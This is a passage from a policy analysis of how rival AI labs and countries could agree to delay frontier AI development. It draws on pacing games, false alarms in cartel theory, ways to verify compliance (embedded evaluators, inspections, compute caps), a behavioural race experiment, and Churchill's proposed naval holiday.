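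When detection is faster than this, both firms in the example eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, because the second firm makes progress while the first is stopped. They may therefore wait for each other and overshoot the ceiling. If detection is fast, a firm gains little by holding out, while each extra day of joint development harms both firms, so the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average lag.

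The proof gives only a loose bound on the average overshoot. In the example, the bound applies when the average lag is below about 20 days. With an average lag of 1 day, the average overshoot is at most about 15 days.

### Trust in a rival's rationality

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. If the rival might instead be a type that never stops, how much a firm must trust its rival depends on how quickly firms notice a stop.

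Two rational firms can then stop in either of two ways. They can stop together at the start, each expecting a rational rival to do the same. Or one can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and notices in time. Stopping first takes more trust, unless detection is fast. With the numbers above and an average lag of 2 years, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
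|---|---|
| below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or race forever |
| above 17.4% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, except near the boundary |

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the odds at the boundary to the actual odds. If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or not, this upper limit is about 4 percent. An irrational rival remains a danger in every zone.

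Faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain. A firm that expects a rational rival to stop now can keep developing and stop only when it sees that the rival has stopped. The faster it can detect this, the less it loses by waiting, because it spends less time developing dangerously after the rival has stopped. But if both firms reason this way, neither stops. The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm that gives its rival an 8.3 percent chance of being rational.

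| Average lag | Stop now, together with a rational rival | Carry on until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first, before any rival does | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 3 years, stopping together is a firm's best plan if it expects its rival to do the same. With a lag of 1 year, the joint stop fails because waiting for confirmation is better. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither firm ever stops. With a lag of 6 months, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At this level of trust, neither firm ever stops if the average lag is between about 7 and 28 months.

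An inspection scheme that cut the lag from 3 years to 1 could therefore do harm, while one that cut it to a few weeks would help. But in this example the setback occurs only when firms give each other about a 7 to 12 percent chance of being rational. Below that range, the firms race even when detection is slow, and above it, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop fails.

A lack of trust also limits what detection can achieve. A firm that thought its rival had less than a 4.7 percent chance of being rational would never stop first, even if the rival would notice immediately that it had stopped. In that case, evidence that the rival takes the danger seriously may be more useful than learning sooner whether it has stopped.

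### False alarms

In both models, news about a rival's development may arrive late but is always accurate. Real evidence would often be ambiguous. For example, a data centre that uses more power than expected might be training a forbidden model or serving more customers. The theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly, shows the harm such ambiguity causes.

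*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members agree to hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the market price falls below a set trigger price, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

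In equilibrium, these price wars break out "without any firm defecting", because demand is low. The firms work out that nobody had a reason to cheat, so they read a low price as a sign of weak demand. They fight the price war anyway, because a firm gains nothing by holding back while the others compete, and because nobody would have a reason to comply if low prices went unpunished. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars don't show that firms have tried and failed to form a cartel. Similarly, a burst of racing between AI labs would not prove that any of them had cheated.

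The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report shows how the losses from false alarms add up. If its payoffs are monthly, each lab gets 3 when both wait, 2 when both race, and 4 when it races while the other waits. Each month, a monitor may raise an alarm, and after an alarm both labs race for a fixed number of months before waiting again. The table gives the shortest joint race that deters cheating, ignoring discounting, if the chance of an alarm is 40 percent when one lab cheats.

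| Chance of a false alarm each month | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of time the labs spend racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 months | 6% |
| 5% | 4 months | 17% |
| 10% | 5 months | 33% |
| 20% | no length is enough | – |

At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, an honest lab will soon set off an alarm anyway, so it gains too little by complying. In this game, cheating has to be more than twice as likely to raise an alarm as honest behaviour. False alarms become more frequent as more labs take part. If each of four labs has a 2 percent chance of causing one in any month, the group can expect a false alarm about every 13 months.

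Labs could reduce this loss by agreeing to a shorter delay. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best when it restricts output less than a monopoly would, because its members are then less tempted to cheat and need fewer or shorter price wars. An agreement that allowed slightly faster development than would be best for safety alone might likewise last longer.

The analogy with cartels is too favourable to AI labs in one respect, because firms can return to their old prices after a price war, but a race leaves more capable models behind. If two labs race for 3 months while safety moves at half their speed, they end up 1.5 months of full-speed work beyond the safe level, and safety needs another 3 months at that rate to catch up. The labs may not want to wait that long. In the pacing model at a hazard of 0.7, two level firms would rather not stop once they have raced for just 0.07 units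 of time. That is about a third of the longest lag the agreement could tolerate, so even a short race over a false alarm could become permanent.

Collecting more evidence before responding makes false alarms rarer. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when monitoring is imperfect and players are patient, reporting information sooner always reduces the scope for cooperation. When monitoring is perfect, faster reporting helps cooperation in the same way as greater patience.

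For example, suppose the monthly readings for the labs in the last table look suspicious 10 percent of the time when both labs are honest and 40 percent of the time when one cheats. If the labs respond to each reading, they spend 33 percent of their time racing. Suppose an inspector instead withholds the readings, reports every 4 months, and raises an alarm only if at least two of the four readings looked suspicious. The chance of a false alarm is then 5 percent per report, compared with a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 4 months of separate readings. Racing for 17 months after each alarm would deter even a lab that cheated in only one month out of four, and the labs would spend 18 percent of their time racing instead of 33.

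In this simple game, cheating earns a lab an extra point each month but no lasting advantage. In the pacing model, the same 4 months would give a defector a permanent 2-month lead, so waiting for better evidence makes a breach more rewarding.

Waiting to respond does less harm when the game has no end and the players are very patient. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) showed that such players can sustain cooperation even when news of what others did arrives after random lags. They do so by putting off their responses until the news has had time to reach everyone. Lab A can't do the same if Lab B is 3 months behind and racing for a decisive prize, because a response in the fourth month would come too late.

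## What would have to be inspected to verify a delay?

How soon lab A would learn that lab B had broken a delay depends on what the delay restricts. If it restricts releases, A only has to watch the market, but if it restricts research, the breach might be two of B's employees testing a new training method on a few chips.

| What the delay restricts | Evidence of compliance | Who can see it | When a breach would appear |
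|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | No new model on sale | Anyone | The same day |
| Large training runs | Records of the work each chip is doing | The lab, the owner of the data centre, and inspectors on site | Within days to inspectors, to others perhaps only when the model comes out |
| Internal use of a new model | Logs of who used it and for what | The lab, and inspectors who can read its logs | Within days or weeks to inspectors, to others perhaps never |
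| Algorithmic research | Code, records of experiments, interviews with staff | The researchers and the people who work beside them | After months, or never |

The times are rough estimates. Releases are the easiest to check, but a delay that covers only releases lets B train its next model in the meantime. Large training runs are harder to hide than research because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but satellite images and electricity bills can't show what the chips are doing.

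Internal use may leave no trace outside the company. Suppose B promises, as Anthropic has, to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. If B breaks the promise on the first day and an inspector reads its logs once a month, the inspector will more likely than not find the breach only after the 14 days are over. A could still retaliate if B hadn't altered the logs, but B would already have used the model for its research.

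Algorithmic research is the search for methods that get a more capable model out of the same chips. It is the hardest to check, because a discovery can start as a conversation, and B can test it on a small model and save it until the delay ends.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded his five principles, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. These outsiders work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

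Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' network architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish.

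OpenAI's November 16 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ by assessor. The table compares two sets of terms with METR's at Anthropic.

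| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | 4 months | 6 weeks, from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions, and nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

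METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four is responsible for checking how fast OpenAI is developing AI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors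 can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Even the access at Anthropic has a serious gap for a rival that wants to verify a delay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company keeps from the public because they are commercially sensitive. This information would show whether a training run had started. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

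A rival would therefore have to take METR's word. That may be enough to verify a delay, because the question is narrower than how Anthropic's models speed up its research. The statement "No pretraining run began before January" would reveal much less to a competitor than an account of that speedup, and the evidence for it would be easier to interpret.

OpenAI's terms are a bigger obstacle. If OpenAI broke a promise not to use a new model internally, Transluce could not publish the evidence, because it would concern an internal-only model. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would learn of the breach but rivals would not.

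Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. The evaluators respond that they take no money and will say publicly what they could not see. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts none for its evaluations either, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

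These safeguards help keep a report honest, but they don't guarantee that there will be one. A company about to break a delay could let the arrangement lapse and say the pilot had ended. Amodei wants a law to require embedded evaluators. That would prevent this, though companies might still pick evaluators they expected to be lenient.

Sharing one evaluator would make it easier to hold all rivals to the same standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a shared evaluator could also pass secrets between them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't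 see the embedded team's work.

Evaluators also need time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three.

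### Inspectors from the rival country

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's frontier AI companies. Under this *whole-lab inspection*, the inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, examine hardware and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computing use.

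Inspectors would first check whether any of the jobs using the most computing power were forbidden research. They could limit how long AI agents work alone and how much computing power the company uses to run its own models, to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unsupervised. If the agreement restricted post-training (the training that follows pretraining), inspectors would measure how much it improved each model and look at which skills the training data covered. Work on safety or medicine could continue while other training stopped.

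Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown need not wait for better monitoring devices. AI companies already save records of their experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors mainly need permission to read them. A common objection is that countries will accept only devices that prove compliance without revealing secrets, and that a determined state could fool the existing ones. Choussat and Khoja agree that such devices aren't ready, but they argue that joint inspection alone could support many years of delay while engineers developed something better.

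The low-tech claim is convincing for large training runs at sites that inspectors know about. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is hard to explain away to someone who can read the schedule and talk to the engineers. Small experiments are easier to disguise. Suppose inspectors examine one in 20 of a lab's computing jobs at random, and B hides 20 forbidden experiments a week among the permitted ones. The inspectors have a 64 percent chance of examining at least one of them in the first week. But if they recognise a disguised experiment only one time in four, their chance of catching B is 22 percent in the first week and reaches 87 percent after 8 weeks. If they start with the largest jobs, they will find training runs sooner but take longer to find small experiments.

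Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI systems could help by reading company records for suspicious activity. The agents in the Hugging Face investigation missed key details even though the records concerned a known incident, which is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Searching for a breach that may not exist is harder, and false alarms could restart the race.

Whole-lab inspection would show a rival country almost all of a lab's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the rival can already get them. Employees change companies, publish their research and post breakthroughs in internal channels that many colleagues can read, and a state can also bribe insiders or break into networks. If they are right, inspection would give away little more.

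Inspections could take away part of lab A's lead even if both labs wait equally long. If lab B has not already stolen A's methods, inspectors from B's government could bring them home. Anthropic's redactions suggest that some research is still secret, because the company saw a reason to hide details from other developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan also risks leaking sensitive information and gives up America's technological lead. They accept this because they consider a race more dangerous.

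Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. This shows that bitter rivals can tolerate inspectors. But an inspector can learn how to build a lab's model by reading its code, whereas counting warheads reveals little about how to build them.

**Undeclared sites.** Inspectors inside known labs can't see a project in a building nobody has told them about. Choussat and Khoja propose finding such projects by counting chips. A few firms make almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare those firms' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity use to look for any missing chips.

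The chip count would have to be very accurate. If the records covered 10 million chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

### Limits on computing

Chips are the centre of the third approach. In the original version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the creation of superintelligence. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

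| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. In the 2026 version, Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

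To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find the chips that already exist. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. They would then track new chips from the factory, and move any group larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually handle some of these checks, but at first inspectors would need continuous physical access.

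The cap of 16 chips works by making secret training slow. The next table shows how long a hidden group of chips would take to complete a run if each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half the H100's rated speed. The costs are based on the 2025 price.

| Hidden chips | Cost | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
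| 1,600 | $50 million | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 4 years |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 4.8 months |

A group of chips that stays within the cap would need 4 years to reach the prohibited level of training. But 1,600 chips could reach it in 2 weeks, and a developer might spread them over 100 sites with 16 at each. The developer would then break the training limit without breaking the cap. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen the run, perhaps greatly, but inspectors would have no large building to find.

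Undeclared chips are therefore the main weakness of this approach too, and Scher and colleagues are less confident than Choussat and Khoja that a count will find them. They reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject a system that tracks only new chips, since the existing ones might be enough to train a dangerous model. They propose combining many sources of evidence, so that a secret project would have to escape all of them.

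A country could also break the agreement openly. Because the chips would still exist, it could resume large training runs quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

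**Research that needs few chips.** A limit on large training runs doesn't stop anyone from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

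Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances frontier AI, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. They argue that governments could monitor the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would allow only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

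This last check detects the research only when somebody uses it. A lab that saved its discovery for a large run after the delay would pass every inspection of its chips. Interviews might reveal the discovery sooner, but only if at least one honest researcher knew about the project and was willing to talk.

### Detection time and the leads at stake

Lab A's earlier deadline, with two months to discover a breach and one to restart, is realistic for American developers, who rarely lead by more than a few months. There may be more time between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which would leave five months for detection if restarting took one.

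Of the three methods, only embedded evaluators are in use, and so far they publish too slowly to meet the shorter deadline reliably. The assessment period for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* ran from February 16 to March 16, and the report appeared on May 19. A breach during that period would have become public 64 to 92 days later, after A's deadline. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was much faster and appeared on November 5.

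Neither report was meant to give a quick warning, and evaluators know what they have found before they publish it. Developers could agree that an evaluator who saw a forbidden training run would tell the other parties the same day, without revealing anything else. That would cut the lag to the time it takes to notice the run, which is probably days with METR's current access at Anthropic. Doing the same at OpenAI would require broader access than the November agreements provide and an exception to the rules on redaction and internal-only models.

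Whole-lab inspection would not need this exception, because the inspectors would report to the rival government. For a large run at a declared site, it could meet either deadline with weeks to spare. But whole-lab inspection, the global chip registry, the cap of 16 and the on-chip mechanisms are all still only proposals.

The time a government has to find a secret site depends on how many chips are hidden there. With 16,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would last almost as long as the five-month deadline, so a government that took three months to find the site would still find it before the run ended. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 23 days.

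None of the three methods would reliably reveal small-scale research within 2 months. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Suppose better algorithms account for half of a lab's progress, and B secretly continues all its algorithmic research while A does none. In a 4-month delay, B gains 2 months on A, too little to overcome A's 3-month lead. In a 7-month delay, B gains 3.5 months and finishes first.

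## What happens when one rival is delayed more than another?

The same rule can delay one lab more than another, even though inspectors may find that both complied. Only the difference between the two delays affects which lab finishes first. If lab A waits *x* months longer than lab B, A's lead shrinks from 3 months to 3 − *x*, so A still finishes first if *x* is below 3. If B waits longer, *x* is negative and A's lead grows.

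But A can only spend its lead safely on extra safety work if it knows how far ahead it is.

### When the finishing dates are uncertain

A real lab can only forecast when it and its rivals will finish. Suppose A's lead over B follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 months and a standard deviation of 4. About two times in three, A would then finish between 7 months ahead of B and 1 month behind. If A waits *x* months longer than B, it finishes first with probability Φ((3 − *x*)/4), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. The table also gives A's chances for a smaller and a larger standard deviation.

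| A's extra delay | Standard deviation of 1 month | Standard deviation of 4 months | Standard deviation of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 1 month | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 2 months | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 months | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If the forecast is good, A can delay by one month with almost no loss in its chance of finishing first. With a standard deviation of 4 months, each month of delay lowers that chance by 8 to 10 percentage points, starting with the first. With a standard deviation of 8 months, each month matters less because the result is already close to a coin toss. The first month of delay lowers A's chance most when the standard deviation is slightly smaller than the lead. Labs that lead by a few months and can't predict their own progress to within a few months are probably near that worst case.

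In the prize example, racing carried a 10 percent risk of disaster. With a 77 percent chance of finishing first, A has an expected payoff of 69.6 from racing. If A alone took one more month and completely removed the risk from its own system, its expected payoff would be at most 69.1. A would therefore refuse a one-month delay even if the delay would make its system perfectly safe, although its average lead is three months.

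Uncertainty about the length of the delay also hurts the leader. Suppose both labs need 4 months on average to pass a safety test, but each lab's time varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 months. The standard deviation of the gap between the labs rises from 4 months to √(4² + 3² + 3²), or 5.8 months, and A's chance of finishing first falls from 0.77 to 0.70. A delay that is equal on average can therefore reduce A's chance about as much as delaying A alone by exactly one month.

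### Whether falling behind makes developers less careful

An extra delay would do more harm if the lab that fell behind made up the time by cutting precautions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play the game described earlier for real money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps.

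Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. When the two players chose differently, the unsafe one got 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

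| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later. That group chose unsafe development more often, but its members also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of it and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

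Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players who had just developed safely were more likely to be unsafe next if their rival had just been unsafe. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of being unsafe after a safe move by its rival, that chance would be about 65 percent after an unsafe one. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the figure would be only 57 percent, and the effect just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

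The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. A player falls one step behind if it is safe in two rounds while its rival is unsafe. After a round in which both were safe, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 percent. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Adding up the coefficients from the fullest analysis shows that the effect also depended on what happened in the previous round.

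| Choices in the last round | Effect of a one-step lead on the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

After making an unsafe choice, a player in front was, if anything, more likely to make another. One reason may be that players got in front by being unsafe, so the leaders included many who were habitually unsafe. Nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, so measuring how an unequal delay affects behaviour would require an experiment that holds back one randomly chosen player in each pair.

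The races were also short, with small stakes and only two players, and a setback hurt only the winner. That last rule can make second place attractive. For example, when the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player is always unsafe, a player that is safe in the first round and then copies its rival finishes half a step behind but expects 16.6 points, while the winner expects 11.8. A lab that finished second in a real race would not be protected from the winner's setback.

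The experiment's game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. Suppose that unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, and that with probability *p* a disaster destroys whatever an unsafe developer has gained. In a short race, the prize outweighs all other income, and two developers who make the same choice share it. If both are unsafe, they earn it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so both would be better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1.

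But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe development does better only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is below 1. With *s* = 1.5, as in the experiment, everyone would be better off if all developed safely once the risk exceeded 33 percent, but unsafe development would keep spreading until the risk reached 78 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the theory to the experiment and included strategies that copy the rival's last move. This version predicted unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent risk and mostly safe play at 90 percent, but players at 90 percent were still unsafe more than half the time. The model fitted their behaviour best when it included a good deal of randomness. So the theory describes the temptation to play unsafe fairly well, but it poorly predicts how much risk is needed to overcome that temptation.

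In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) extended the model to developers that compete with different numbers of rivals, though none has a head start. When a few highly connected developers competed with many others, unsafe development became less common in the range where it would otherwise spread against everyone's interest. In short races, these hubs tended to be slower and safer. When the researchers made a few hubs permanently safe, many of the developers around them became safer too.

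This suggests that an extra delay for the most influential developer might do some good by example. But the effect almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's income by its number of rivals, and it didn't occur when every developer competed with every other. The few frontier labs all compete with one another, so they look more like the case in which hubs make no difference. The experiment matched people in pairs, so it can't settle this.

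### When the leader waits for the follower

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader accepts the whole delay by waiting for the follower to catch up. The follower can move quickly during this time without adding danger, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. It also has a reason to hurry, since waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer it has to wait.

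In their example, the leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. Safe development advances at half of racing speed, so the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. The table uses the same formulas to compare the leader's two earlier payoffs, 0.3396 and 0.3448, with the alternatives. It gives each firm's value as a multiple of that firm's initial profit rate.

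| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace from the start, and the gap never closes | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The leader paces until the follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| The leader paces until the follower catches up, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 | 0.345 |

The leader could lose 0.005 or gain 0.025 by waiting, so it should wait if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace after catching up. In the prize example, A had to be 98 percent sure of B before waiting made sense. The threshold is much lower here because a firm that loses its lead still earns profits, while a lab that loses a race for a single prize gets nothing.

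Both firms would rather keep the gap between them fixed than race, but the follower would prefer to catch up. The leader's profits start 35 percent higher, so both changes are measured in units of the follower's starting profit. If the follower catches up, it gains 0.069 and the leader loses 0.041. An unequal delay is therefore worth more to the two firms together than an equal one, and the follower could pay the leader to wait and still gain. If only the leader's progress is dangerous, delaying the follower as well gives up profit without making anyone safer.

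In this example, waiting at once is better for the leader than racing forever only if the gap is below 0.29 units, about three times the gap in the table. Beyond that, the leader loses more from the years of waiting than it gains from a safe future. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a less advanced firm is harmless. If B is careless and its systems are already dangerous at A's present level, letting B catch up adds a second source of danger before the two firms begin to pace together.

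### Why a follower would accept second place

In the prize example, B had no reason to accept an equal delay because it was certain to finish second. With a standard deviation of 4 months, B has a 23 percent chance of finishing first, so it could also gain from making the winning system safer. The 4-month delay then raises B's expected payoff from 20.4 to 20.8, giving B only a small reason to accept it.

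Winston Churchill tried to persuade a follower, Germany, to accept such a delay when he headed the British navy before the First World War. The two countries were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain launched 29 of them between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17 (Maurer, 2014). Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", in which both countries would build no new capital ships for a year.

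Churchill told the House of Commons in March 1913 that "in the sphere of naval competition everything is relative" (Hansard, *Mr Churchill's Statement*). He said a 30-knot ship had no greater advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship had over a 17-knot one, but cost perhaps twice as much. If nobody built anything for 12 months, he argued, relative strengths would stay the same and every country would save money. This is the argument for equal delay, except that the delay saves money instead of imposing an absolute cost.

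Churchill's terms were fairly generous. In March 1912, he offered to cancel five British ships if Germany cancelled three, which roughly matched the existing ratio. In 1913, he twice offered to cancel four if Germany cancelled two. If both countries had built those six ships, Britain's ratio to Germany would have risen slightly, so the holiday would have left Germany a little better placed.

Germany still declined. The Kaiser replied to the first offer that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and the German government never answered it officially. In February 1914, Churchill told the Commons that Germany had not slowed down (Hansard, 1914). Since his first offer, it had added three battleships and two small cruisers to its programme.

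Accounts differ on whether a formal proposal would have been better received. According to Hansard (1914), a member of parliament understood that Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, had promised a committee that Germany would examine any definite proposal with goodwill. Maurer writes that Tirpitz told the same committee that Germany would reject a formal proposal.

Germany could have resumed building after a one-year holiday, so the holiday would not have made it second for ever. But Tirpitz had reason to doubt that building would resume. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in parliament in 1912, and treasury officials wanted to spend less on the fleet. He also feared that idle shipyards would cause unemployment. Britain's government faced pressure to economise too, but Churchill promised to keep its lead whatever Germany did. An equal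 pause can therefore become an unequal delay if one side finds it harder to restart. If B lost staff during a 4-month pause and needed 2 extra months to recover, A's lead would grow from 3 months to 5.

The two governments also wanted different kinds of agreement. Churchill presented the naval holiday as something each country could do without negotiating, and said bargains would only lead to disputes. Germany wanted a political understanding with Britain first, to improve its strategic position. Churchill's offer would have saved Germany money but kept its navy second to Britain's, and Germany had built its fleet to challenge Britain.

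**The Washington treaty.** Nine years later, a follower, Japan, did accept a lower rank. In February 1922 it signed a treaty in Washington with the United States, the British Empire, France and Italy that limited their capital ships by tonnage. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5 to 5 to 3, with Japan third, and the U.S. Navy counts it among the treaty's chief agreements.

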